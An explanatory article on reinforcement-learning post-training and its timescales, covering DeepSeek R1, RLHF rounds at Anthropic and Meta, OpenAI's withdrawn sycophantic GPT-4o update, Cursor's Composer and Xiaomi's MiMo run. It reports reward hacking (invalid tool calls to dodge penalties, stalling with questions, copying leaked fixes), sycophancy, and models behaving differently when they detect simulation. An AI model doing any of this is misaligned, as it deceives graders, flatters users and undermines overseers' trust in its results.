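# Reinforcement-learning post-training as a weeks-long loop in AI development

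## The stages of training a language model and how long each takes

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its output depends on billions of numbers called weights, which are set during training. The longest stage, pretraining, uses a very large body of text. Post-training, a group of shorter stages, then turns the result into a model that follows instructions and solves problems. Since 2024, reinforcement learning (RL) has taken up a growing share of post-training. In RL, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

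A developer can post-train the same pretrained model many times, and each round takes far less time than pretraining a new one. This makes RL post-training a medium-speed loop in AI development. Each round supposedly takes weeks, though that estimate depends on which events mark its start and end.

### From raw text to a reasoning model

The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published unusually detailed descriptions of two models that start from the same pretrained weights. DeepSeek-V3 is an ordinary assistant, and DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model that learned through RL to work through a problem in a long chain of intermediate text before answering.

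DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), training it to predict each token from the ones before it. The text already contains the right answers, so nobody has to label it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour). On the company's 2,048 processors, that is about 1,300 hours, or 54 days. Researchers also measure training in FLOP, or single floating-point operations. The research organisation Epoch AI uses a rule of thumb of six FLOP per weight per token. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token, so its pretraining took roughly 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3 × 10²⁴, FLOP. Both units measure work rather than elapsed time, which also depends on the number of processors. Twice as many can finish the same job in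 about half the days if they share it efficiently.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but has not been trained to act as an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it this role. The developer collects requests with good answers and trains the model to reproduce the answers token by token, which is the same kind of training signal as in pretraining but with different data. For R1, DeepSeek started with a few thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational style and later used about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 of these were reasoning problems, and the rest covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions.

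Many requests have no single right answer to copy. Preference training handles these by comparing answers. Judges, usually people, choose the better of two answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and its scores guide the training. DeepSeek used its own V3 model as the judge. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), V3 rated each pair of answers four times, with the order shuffled, and the company kept 66,000 pairs with a clear gap between the two answers. It trained another reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labeled "safe" or "unsafe".

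RL on checkable tasks scores a model's attempts by checking their results, so it needs neither example answers to imitate nor subjective judgments of quality. DeepSeek's 26,000 mathematics questions each come with a reference answer, and an attempt earns 1 if its final answer matches and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, the software runs the code against hidden test cases. A complete attempt is called a rollout, and whatever scores it is called the grader. An environment consists of the task, the simulated setting in which the model works, and the means of checking the result. For a competition problem, that may be a question and an answer key; for a bug fix, it is a faulty program, a description of the fault and a set of tests. An RL step is one update of the weights, made after a batch of rollouts.

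A grader rewards only what it measures, so a model can learn to score well without doing what the task was meant to require, which is called reward hacking. DeepSeek saw this with its reward model for helpfulness. As training went on, the reward kept rising while the trained model's results on competitive programming fell. The company therefore graded mathematics and code with fixed rules, and used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final RL stage.

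Textbook accounts put the post-training stages in a fixed order. Nathan Lambert's slides for the RLHF Book, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, go from instruction tuning to preference tuning to RL on verifiable tasks. DeepSeek mixed these stages. It first made an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying RL directly to the base model, then built R1 in four further stages and tested the weights after each. The tests included AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, and Arena-Hard, in which a language model judges answers to open-ended requests.

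| Weights | Training that produced them | AIME 2024 (%) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Base model, then RL on checkable tasks | 77.9 | 53.6 |
| R1 Dev1 | Base model, then fine-tuning on a few thousand examples | 59.0 | 77.0 |
| R1 Dev2 | Dev1, then RL on checkable tasks | 74.0 | 73.2 |
| R1 Dev3 | Base model again, then fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 | Dev3, then RL on checkable tasks and preferences | 79.8 | 92.3 |

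RL on checkable tasks raised Dev1's mathematics score by 15 points but did not improve its performance on open-ended requests. The last stage, which added preference rewards, raised scores by almost 17 points on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, and by under two on AIME, a mathematics test.

The training signals also differ enormously in how much information they provide. Toby Ord estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that a model in pretraining can gain up to 16 bits of information from each token at the start and about 3 bits for most of the run. A pass-or-fail grader provides at most one bit per rollout, which may be more than 10,000 tokens long. Ord describes these figures as upper limits on what a model could learn. The single bit may also be more useful than most, since it always concerns the task being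 trained, while much internet text is irrelevant to anything a user will ask. The comparison still helps explain why RL comes after pretraining. RL refines what a base model can already do some of the time, but it would be far too slow for teaching a language from scratch.

### Three ways to improve a system, and their speeds

A developer can improve a product without changing the model's weights by changing its scaffolding, which is the prompts, tools and code around the model. OpenAI did this at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest that allowed 50 submissions per problem. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), its model would have averaged 156 points by submitting candidate programs at random, but scored 213 with the same weights and a procedure that picked the most promising candidates. OpenAI does not say how long the procedure took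 to build. Hours to days is a fair estimate for scaffolding in general, but it is inferred from the nature of the work, which is writing and testing code with no training run to wait for.

Post-training times vary more, from hours to weeks. *PostTrainBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can post-train other models by themselves, gives them ten hours. All of the agents relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, and only those built on Anthropic's Claude models tried any RL, as a second stage. Small RL runs take about a day. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) reports four runs on models of 4 and 9 billion weights that lasted between 19.6 and 23.6 hours on six processors. R1 is more than seventy times the size of the 9-billion-weight model. R1-Zero trained on 512 processors for 198 hours, a little over eight days, and R1's training took "about 4 days, or roughly 80 hours" on the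 same machines. The published total of 41,000 GPU-hours matches the 80-hour figure. Back to back, the two runs would take less than twelve days.

Pretraining takes months. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining run took 54 days, not counting the earlier work on its data and design. Extending the length of text the model can handle then took another 119,000 GPU-hours.

The gap in speed comes largely from reuse. DeepSeek started from V3-Base to train the V3 assistant, R1-Zero and R1. It also returned to V3-Base within R1's pipeline, so Dev3 inherited training data from Dev2 but no weights. DeepSeek reused data across models too. R1's fine-tuning set included data from V3's, V3's post-training used the output of an early R1-series model, and DeepSeek used the 800,000 examples to fine-tune six smaller models from other companies' families. A developer can also continue from a finished reasoning model, as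 OpenAI did when it trained its olympiad model starting from o1. Some companies publish the base model separately. Xiaomi, for example, offers both MiMo-V2.5-Pro and its base model for download.

Later rounds of training, however, inherit the base model's gaps. DeepSeek suspects that R1 mixes languages because its base model was trained mainly on Chinese and English. The base model also limits which tasks RL can use. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, recommends testing the model on the tasks before budgeting for a run, because RL helps where the model already solves 20 to 80 per cent of them. Near zero there are too few successes to reinforce, and near 100 per cent there is little left to learn. Ord's arithmetic also favours tasks of middling difficulty, since a pass-or-fail result provides a full bit of information only when the model succeeds half the time, and less than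 a third of a bit when it succeeds one time in twenty.

### Four time spans

The question "How long does a round take?" has at least four answers. In an invented example, a company starts work on version 2.1 of its model on day 0. Staff write environments and test ideas on small models. On day 60 they launch a full-sized run, and on day 68 they abandon it because the model has learned to fool a grader. On day 90 the company releases version 2.0, which another team had finished in the meantime. The run that produces 2.1 starts on day 110 and ends on day 124, and the software saves the weights once a day. Testing lasts until day 150, when the company releases 2.1.

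| Time span | What it measures | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint interval | Time between successive saved or deployed sets of weights | 1 day |
| Run duration | Start to end of one training run | 14 days |
| Version interval | Public release of one model to public release of the next in its line | 60 days |
| Development cycle | Start of work on a version to its completion, with research, preparation, failed runs and testing | 150 days |

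All four figures are correct for the same model, though the development cycle is more than ten times as long as the run and 150 times as long as the checkpoint interval. The version interval is also shorter than the development cycle because the two teams worked in parallel, so a new version every two months does not show that a version can be made in two months.

Real cases show similar gaps. Xiaomi put an early test build of MiMo-V2-Pro on a public platform under the name Hunter Alpha and introduced the model about a week later, after what it called "a week of continuous iteration". That is close to a one-week checkpoint interval, though the iteration may have included changes to scaffolding, and it is little evidence of how long the model took to make. Figures for individual training runs can also leave out other work. In *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (2026), single post-training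 runs took about 12 to 24 hours, but the paper's experiments together used 2,000 to 2,500 GPU-hours. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* excludes earlier research and trial experiments from its published cost. Epoch AI warns that developing a reasoning model may take far more compute than the main run, because laboratories may need many parallel experiments to find problems and reward models that work. It found no developer that publishes the figure.

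### What changed in September 2024

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its o1 reasoning model. RL was already a familiar part of post-training, mostly as preference training, but it was a small addition to pretraining. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy on AIME kept rising with the logarithm of the compute used for RL, and also rose when the model had longer to think before answering. With one attempt per problem, the earlier GPT-4o solved 9.3 per cent of the 2024 AIME, o1-preview 44.6 and the full o1 74.4. The gains were mainly in tasks where graders can check answers. People who compared o1-preview with GPT-4o strongly preferred o1-preview for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks. Other developers quickly followed. DeepSeek used 5,000 GPU-hours to post-train V3 and 147,000 to train R1 and R1-Zero from the same base model.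 In April 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that o3, the successor to o1, had used ten times the training compute and that performance was still improving.

A main source of progress had thus moved to a stage that developers can repeat without pretraining again, which makes the idea of a weeks-long loop persuasive. Yet OpenAI's announcement of o1 gives no durations, and the model's release date is a poor guide to them. Lambert pointed out in Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* that the released model performed somewhere between GPT-4o and the o1 shown in the published charts, so OpenAI already had better weights than it was selling. DeepSeek's V3 report, published in December 2024, a month before R1 came out, likewise describes learning from an R1-series model. Companies can use new weights before releasing them, and release dates alone don't show how much earlier. Checking the claim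 "measured in weeks" therefore requires different evidence for each time span: GPU-hours and training logs for the run, deployment records for checkpoints, and public release dates for versions. Outsiders have the least evidence about the development cycle, which determines how quickly a developer can turn a new idea into a finished model.

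## Repeated rounds of training on human preferences

Developers were retraining language models every week before reasoning models existed. Anthropic did so for about five weeks in a project it published in April 2022, more than two years before OpenAI released o1-preview. The method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the form of preference training that uses a reward model's scores as the reward in RL. Where published figures allow an estimate, the RL run took a day or two. Collecting the human comparisons used to train the reward model took longer.

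### How a reward model turns choices into scores

At Anthropic, paid crowdworkers chatted with models with 52 billion weights. At each turn, they saw two possible replies, picked the more helpful one and continued the conversation from it. In a separate task, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one. Bai, Jones and colleagues trained reward models on both sets of choices (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022).

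A reward model takes a request and an answer and returns a single number, r. The number means nothing alone, but the difference between two answers' scores gives the probability that a person will prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give 50 per cent. A lead of one point gives 73 per cent and a lead of two points gives 88.

To train such a model, a developer needs a measure of how badly its scores fit the choices people made. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta describes using the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's actual choice:

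loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

As in the first formula, σ(x) is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). If the reward model scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the chosen answer one point lower, the loss is 1.31, and the training software makes a larger correction to the weights. Meta's annotators also recorded how strongly they preferred an answer, and Meta tried requiring a wider score gap for strong preferences. Accuracy on the clearest pairs rose from 79.1 to 80.7 per cent, while the average over all pairs barely changed from about 63 per cent.

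The choices are noisy, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own crowdworkers on only about 63 per cent of comparisons. An average of 63 per cent is therefore better than it seems next to the 50 per cent that guessing would give.

In the RL stage, the language model (called the policy) writes answers and the reward model scores them. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting model:

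total reward = r − β × D(policy, starting model)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities for its answers have moved from the starting model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Meta found that the penalty made training more stable and reduced reward hacking. Bai and colleagues used a penalty so weak that they thought it might be unnecessary.

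### Why one set of comparisons is not enough

A reward model learns from answers written by earlier models. RL then pushes the policy towards answers that score higher than almost all of those, where the reward model had little training data.

Bai and colleagues measured the resulting error by splitting their comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. They trained a policy against one reward model and checked its scores with the other. The scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. Beyond that, the reward model used in training gave higher average scores, which suggests that the policy was exploiting mistakes specific to that reward model. The test may miss part of the problem, since two reward models built from the same workers' choices can share mistakes. When crowdworkers compared snapshots of the final policies directly, the improvement was also well below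 what the scores had predicted, though differences between the test conversations and live ones explain part of that gap.

To fix this, they kept collecting comparisons of answers from the newest policy. They trained the best policy they could, let crowdworkers talk to it, and added the new comparisons to the old ones. They then trained new reward models on all the comparisons, and new policies against those reward models. In each round, they trained a new policy instead of continuing to train the previous one's weights.

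RL also tends to make a model's answers more alike, so the workers would have had less varied answers to compare from a single new policy. Anthropic instead gave them several snapshots from different rounds at once.

### Weekly rounds at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic collected 22,000 comparisons of helpfulness in its weekly rounds, adding to 96,000 from two earlier phases. One of those phases used the initial model. The other used a procedure that generated several answers, typically 16, and showed the worker the one with the highest score. About 20 people on one crowdwork platform had supplied roughly 80 per cent of the data when Anthropic reviewed their work.

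Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies from the weekly rounds to the earlier ones, but the weekly policies also had more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test of two policies, each based on about 44,000 comparisons. The comparisons for one policy came entirely from the initial model, while those for the other came in equal parts from the initial model, the best-of-several procedure and the weekly policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy based on the mixture. Only a third of that mixture came from the weekly policies, so the result is stronger evidence for collecting comparisons of better answers than for a weekly schedule.

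Meta worked on a much larger scale for Llama 2-Chat, released in July 2023. It collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 in the first to 249,356 in the last. Meta hired more annotators over those weeks, and the annotators became faster with practice. It used this data to train five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5.

Meta's reward models rated Llama 2-Chat above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after the third version. Because those reward models might favour the policy trained against them, Meta also used GPT-4 as a judge. The final version still won more than 60 per cent of the time, though by a smaller margin than with the reward models. The result was closer with human evaluators, who preferred the largest Llama 2-Chat model in 36 per cent of comparisons and ChatGPT in 32.5 per cent, and called 31.5 per cent a tie. The prompts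 included no coding or reasoning tasks.

Safety also improved over the rounds. Meta asked testers to provoke forbidden answers and counted how many successful prompts each person wrote per hour. For the smallest model, with 7 billion weights, the figure fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of testing and retraining.

Some rounds made the model worse at particular tasks. RLHF-V3, for example, was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. Until then, Meta had trained each version only on the best answers sampled from the previous one, so the model could lose a skill that was rare in those samples. Meta then began including top-scoring answers from all earlier versions and reports that this fixed the problem, though it gives no figures.

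Labelling set the pace of Meta's rounds because it took longer than the RL runs. For its later versions, Meta used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an RL algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. One iteration on the 70-billion-weight model took about 330 seconds, and Meta ran between 200 and 400 iterations, so a run took about 18 to 37 hours, while each batch of comparisons took a week. This estimate excludes the time spent training reward models and generating other training data. Meta also chose between candidate models by reward-model score "to save costs and increase iteration speed", and kept human evaluation for major versions.

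A weekly batch did not mean a weekly version, either. Five versions from 14 batches works out at nearly three weeks each.

The comparisons also became harder to make. As Llama 2-Chat improved, annotators more often rated two answers as nearly equal. Anthropic's reward model showed the same effect. It correctly predicted the workers' choice for 74 per cent of pairs from the initial model, 70 per cent from the best-of-several procedure and 67 per cent from the weekly policies. Developers thus needed more comparisons, or harder prompts, to get as much information from later rounds.

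Meta simplified the training for Llama 3 in 2024. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it ran six rounds, each consisting of supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a reward model's scores. Its basic loss has the same form as the reward model's, with r replaced by a quantity computed from the policy:

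r = β × log(policy's probability of the answer / starting model's probability of the answer)

DPO training makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the starting model. The policy does not have to generate new answers during the run, which saves a lot of compute. Meta also tried PPO and found that DPO needed less compute and performed better, especially at following instructions.

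Llama 3 still had a reward model, but Meta used it to prepare the fine-tuning data. For each prompt, the best model from the previous round typically generated 10 to 30 answers, and the reward model selected one to train on. Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, but ran DPO mainly on the latest batches because they came from models closest to the one being trained. Annotators could also edit the answer they preferred, which gave Meta a third, better answer to rank above the other two. As the model improved, Meta gave it more complex prompts in areas where it was weak.

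DPO reduced the computation needed but did not remove the need for people. Meta collected new preference annotations in each of the six rounds. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes repeated RLHF as effective but "expensive and time-consuming", and many groups could not afford it. In *RLHF Workflow* (2024), Dong, Xiong and colleagues replaced human annotators with a preference model trained on public datasets. This removes the wait for new labels but brings back the original weakness unless someone retrains the preference model as the policy improves.

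### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A company with a popular product can collect judgements from its users instead of hiring annotators. In the spring of 2025, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, who could mark any answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI used those marks as a reward in an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time, and withdrew the update within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model in May 2024, or about one every ten weeks. Each involved new post-training. Staff often tested many small changes separately and then combined them in a single model. OpenAI started from a pretrained base model, fine-tuned it on good answers, and ran RL with several reward signals at once. These signals measured whether an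 answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users liked it.

For the April update, OpenAI changed how it used feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Sycophancy here means flattering users and agreeing with them too readily, including when they are angry or about to act on impulse. Training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably made it worse, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

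Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding and chat, as well as safety tests, and had experienced staff talk to the model. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions and usage. The automated results generally looked good and the users seemed to like the model, but some of the expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, so these impressions were the only evidence against the update, and OpenAI released it on the basis of the positive test results.

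OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions included in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Both changes were quick because neither required training. OpenAI was still investigating what had gone wrong when it published its account on 2 May.

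OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A faster loop makes that mistake easier to make, because a thumbs-up arrives within seconds, while harm from bad advice may take weeks to appear and can't be included in a reward until it does.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to let behavioural problems block a release, and sometimes to let volunteers try a model before launch. These checks are sensible, but they add steps between training and release. Experts interviewed by Fortune (2025) saw no easy fix and considered sycophancy an industry-wide problem.

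### Cursor's five-hour checkpoints

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has shortened the loop much further. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company trains its coding model, Composer, on customers' behaviour and releases a new checkpoint as often as every five hours.

In each cycle, Cursor's editor records how customers respond to the current checkpoint's work. Cursor gathers billions of tokens from these interactions, converts the responses into rewards, and uses the rewards to adjust the model's weights. It then runs a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to check the new checkpoint for significant losses in performance. If the results are good, the new checkpoint replaces the old one and the cycle repeats.

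Cursor had already used this method for Tab, its model for completing code as the user types. According to RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, and its reward depended on whether users accepted or rejected a suggestion. Composer does longer tasks, so its rewards are harder to define.

Speed helps keep the data on-policy, meaning that it comes from the same weights Cursor is about to update, or very similar ones. If the model had changed a lot since the data was collected, training would be less reliable and more likely to reinforce a habit past the point where it helps. Anthropic and Meta collected new comparisons for much the same reason. Even with fresh data, the signal from users is noisy, so Cursor needs large batches to see progress.

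Feedback from real users is also attractive because it is more realistic than simulation. Cursor trains Composer mainly in simulated coding environments, and a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell when an environment is simulated, and then behaves differently.

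Cursor tested the results on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test among customers using Auto, the setting that chooses a model for them.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits remain in the user's code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up message | −3.13% |
| Waiting time (latency) | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements, but the evidence is thin. Cursor does not report the margin of error, the number of users, the length of the test or how many checkpoints separated the two versions. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate the average gain from a five-hour cycle. The first two measures also reflect the kind of user response that Cursor trains on, so their improvement shows that the training worked as intended, but not that Composer can solve harder problems.

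The training also produced reward hacking. Composer works by calling tools, such as those for reading a file or running a command. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not result in a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

In a second case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. Asking is often the right thing to do when a request is unclear, which made the problem harder to spot. But the reward never discouraged further questions, and without a change the rate of editing would have fallen sharply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

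Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks less likely to succeed. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but people trying to finish their work will object to the cheating. This argument assumes that the reward captures what users want. GPT-4o's sycophancy is a good counterexample, because the users in OpenAI's test seemed to like the faulty model. Coding may be safer because bad code eventually fails, but it may fail long after the editor has recorded the edit as accepted.

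### Faster rounds, or a different kind of training?

Cursor's loop has the same basic design as Anthropic's in 2022. People react to the latest model's work, their reactions become rewards, and a new model replaces the old one. The two loops differ in the starting point of each update.

| Model | Source of judgements | Approximate time between updates | Starting point of each update |
|---|---|---|---|
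| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | Paid crowdworkers | One week | The initial language model |
| Llama 2-Chat, 2023 | Paid annotators | Three weeks per version | The base model |
| GPT-4o, 2024–2025 | Several reward signals, later including users' thumbs marks | Ten weeks per major update | A pretrained base model |
| Composer, 2026 | Users' responses in the editor | Five hours at the fastest | The checkpoint in use |

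Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI rebuilt their models' post-training in each round, which takes longer but lets the developer change the data, methods or reward throughout. Cursor instead adjusts a finished model. This can correct habits that annoy people, such as making edits they later undo, but the training data is limited to what customers already ask Composer to do.

Five hours is the time between checkpoints, so the loop is better understood as fine adjustment than as a much faster way to make new versions. Many small corrections may add up, but Cursor has not published a measurement of their combined effect, and it still trains Composer mostly in simulated environments.

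The loop may also slow down. Users currently respond to most suggested edits within an hour. As Composer takes on longer tasks, Cursor expects people to check back only every few hours or less often. Their judgements should be clearer because they will be looking at finished work, but each five-hour cycle will include fewer judgements.

### Preferences and checkable tasks in the same model

Newer models use preference training alongside RL on checkable tasks. Meta took a step in this direction with Llama 3. Training its largest model on code the model had written itself did not help, and could even make it worse. Meta then had Llama 3 write about a million coding dialogues, run its solutions against tests, and revise those that failed. About 20 per cent of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision. Meta kept only the dialogues that passed every check and used them for supervised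 fine-tuning. It therefore used the tests to select training examples, not as a reward in RL.

OpenAI trained GPT-4o with rewards for both correctness and users' approval in a single RL stage. Weighting these signals is difficult because adding one reduces the influence of the others. DeepSeek partly avoided this problem in R1 by adding preference rewards only near the end of the final RL stage. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on harder tasks than its predecessor and separately worked on its communication style and how much effort it puts into a task. Existing benchmarks measure those qualities poorly, so people still have to judge them.

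Tasks with checkable answers remove one cause of the weekly schedule. A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's answers move beyond those the reward model was trained on, but the correct answer to a mathematics problem stays the same as the policy improves. A developer can therefore keep training on the problem without stopping to collect new human comparisons, at least until the policy solves it nearly every time.

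## What happens during a reasoning-model reinforcement-learning run

The length of an RL run on checkable tasks depends on how quickly machines can attempt the tasks, check the results and adjust the model's weights. In September 2026, Xiaomi trained its MiMo-V2.6-Pro model with 30 weight updates. Each update used about 25,000 attempts, and the run reportedly took less than six days.

### One step, from tasks to new weights

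DeepSeek trained R1 with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and Xiaomi used a version of it for MiMo-V2.6. A passing score means little by itself, since the task may be easy, so both GRPO and PPO, the algorithm Meta used for Llama 2-Chat, compare it with an expected score. PPO trains a second network to predict that score. GRPO instead runs the model on the same task several times and uses the average score of this group of attempts, or rollouts, as the baseline.

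One RL step has five parts:

1. The training software selects a batch of tasks.
2. The model attempts each task several times. It chooses each token partly at random, so the attempts differ.
3. A grader scores every attempt.
4. The software compares each score with the average for the same task. The difference is the rollout's advantage.
5. The software changes the weights, making the tokens in better-than-average rollouts more likely and those in worse-than-average rollouts less likely.

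The formula for the fourth part is short:

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

Suppose a model makes four attempts to fix a bug, and only the second passes the tests. The average reward is 0.25.

| Rollout | Test result | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fail | 0 | −0.25 |
| B | Pass | 1 | +0.75 |
| C | Fail | 0 | −0.25 |
| D | Fail | 0 | −0.25 |

The update pushes up the probability of B's tokens three times as hard as it pushes down the probability of the tokens in each failed rollout. If three of the four rollouts had passed, each pass would have had an advantage of only +0.25, and the one failure −0.75. A success therefore counts for more on a task the model usually fails. DeepSeek's version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which would change the table's advantages to +1.73 and −0.58. Xiaomi's version omits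 that division.

If all four rollouts pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Xiaomi's software discards such groups and generates replacements, so tasks that are far too easy or too hard make a step take longer.

To update the weights, the software calculates a loss for each token the model wrote:

loss = −ratio × advantage × log(probability of the token)

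The loss falls when a token with a positive advantage becomes more probable or one with a negative advantage becomes less probable. The ratio corrects for rollouts that came from slightly older weights. If a token had a probability of 0.10 when the model generated it and has 0.15 under the weights now in training, the ratio is 1.5. A very large or very small ratio makes the correction unreliable, so Xiaomi's software ignored tokens whose ratio fell outside a range, initially 0.2 to 5. Xiaomi adjusted the range during the run to keep the model's token choices from becoming too predictable or too random.

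Basic GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, even though a long successful rollout may contain many mistakes. Xiaomi's software instead gave tokens in faulty tool calls and badly formatted output no credit in successful rollouts and an extra penalty in failed ones.

### Xiaomi's 30 steps

MiMo-V2.6-Pro has 1.02 trillion weights and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Xiaomi trained a smaller model, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, in the same way. It has 310 billion weights and uses 15 billion per token. According to the company's technical report, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), each step has 1,568 tasks with 16 rollouts per task. That is 25,088 rollouts per step, or about 750,000 over 30 steps.

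The rollouts averaged roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens. In a typical coding task, the model reads files, edits them, runs commands and responds to the output, perhaps over many turns. Coding made up 68 per cent of the tasks. Visual design accounted for 13 per cent, general use of software tools for 12, cybersecurity for 4, and following instructions spread through a long text for 3.

The grader depended on the task. For coding, the software ran tests. For cybersecurity, the model had to write an input that triggered a known fault in a program, and a fixed rule checked that the program crashed in the right way and place. No rule can pick out the best-looking website, so for open-ended design a grader compared the finished pages from the same group.

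Pro's run cost about $2.62 million and Flash's about $850,000.

| Part of Pro's run | Share of cost | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Generating rollouts | 43.8% | $1.15 million |
| Updating the weights | 43.5% | $1.14 million |
| Grading | 12.7% | $0.33 million |

That is about $3.50 per rollout for Pro, including 44 cents for grading. This cost breakdown does not show how the six days were divided, because grading ran while other rollouts were still in progress.

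Grading cost this much because, for most coding tasks, Xiaomi wanted to measure more than whether an attempt passed. An AI grader compared all the attempts in a group, using the code and the test results, and ranked the ones that had passed. It ranked patches higher if they were precise, made no unnecessary changes and followed the existing code's conventions. The software then moved some of the advantage from the weaker passes to the better ones.

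In a group of four attempts with two passes, for example, each pass starts with an advantage of +0.5. If the grader halves the weight of one pass, its advantage falls to +0.33 and the other's rises to +0.67. The total stays at 1, so training on the group still reinforces success as strongly overall as before.

The extra grading can also save time by keeping rollouts shorter. Xiaomi trained Flash on coding tasks alone, once with the group grader and once without. Without the grader, rollouts quickly grew longer and more of them hit the length limit, which made it hard to keep improving the pass rate. With it, the pass rate kept rising through step 52, while the number of turns stayed roughly level and the token count grew only gradually. This experiment was much smaller, with a batch size of 128, so the benefit in the main run may have been different.

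The same grader checked for reward hacking. In earlier experiments, models asked to repair an old version of a program had downloaded a newer version and copied the fix. When the grader confirmed that a rollout depended on a leaked or outside answer, the software set that rollout's reward to zero before calculating the group's average. Confirmed cases stayed below 2 per cent of rollouts throughout both runs, though this figure excludes any cheating that the grader missed.

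Pro's score on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6 per cent over its run, and Flash's rose from 48.7 to 65.7 per cent.

### Did the run really take less than six days?

The figure comes from Xiaomi, as reported in Franzen's VentureBeat article on the model's release, *'Better than DeepSeek'* (2026). The text of the technical report gives the costs but no total in days. Xiaomi did show the run on a public web page while it was happening. According to TechNode's *Xiaomi livestreams MiMo-V2.6 reinforcement-learning runs* (2026), the page took its data directly from the training logs and included step times and running costs. Press reports of that data allow a rough check of Xiaomi's figure.

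In one reading reported in World Journal's Chinese-language news article *每小時成本超3萬美元 小米MiMo羅福莉直播大模型訓練過程*, Pro had been training for 43 hours and had cost $890,000, or about $20,700 an hour. At that rate, $2.62 million would cover 127 hours (5.3 days), or a little over four hours per step. Flash had cost $397,000 over 38 hours, and the same calculation gives a total of about 81 hours. Both estimates assume a steady hourly cost. If the cost counter stopped whenever the run crashed, the true durations would be longer.

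Pro's RL run could not have lasted much more than six days. The reading dates from about 17 September, which puts the start of the run on about 15 September if the page's clock kept going during interruptions. VentureBeat reported the model's release on the evening of 21 September, California time, and the technical report describes a further stage of training after RL, which would have used some of the time in between.

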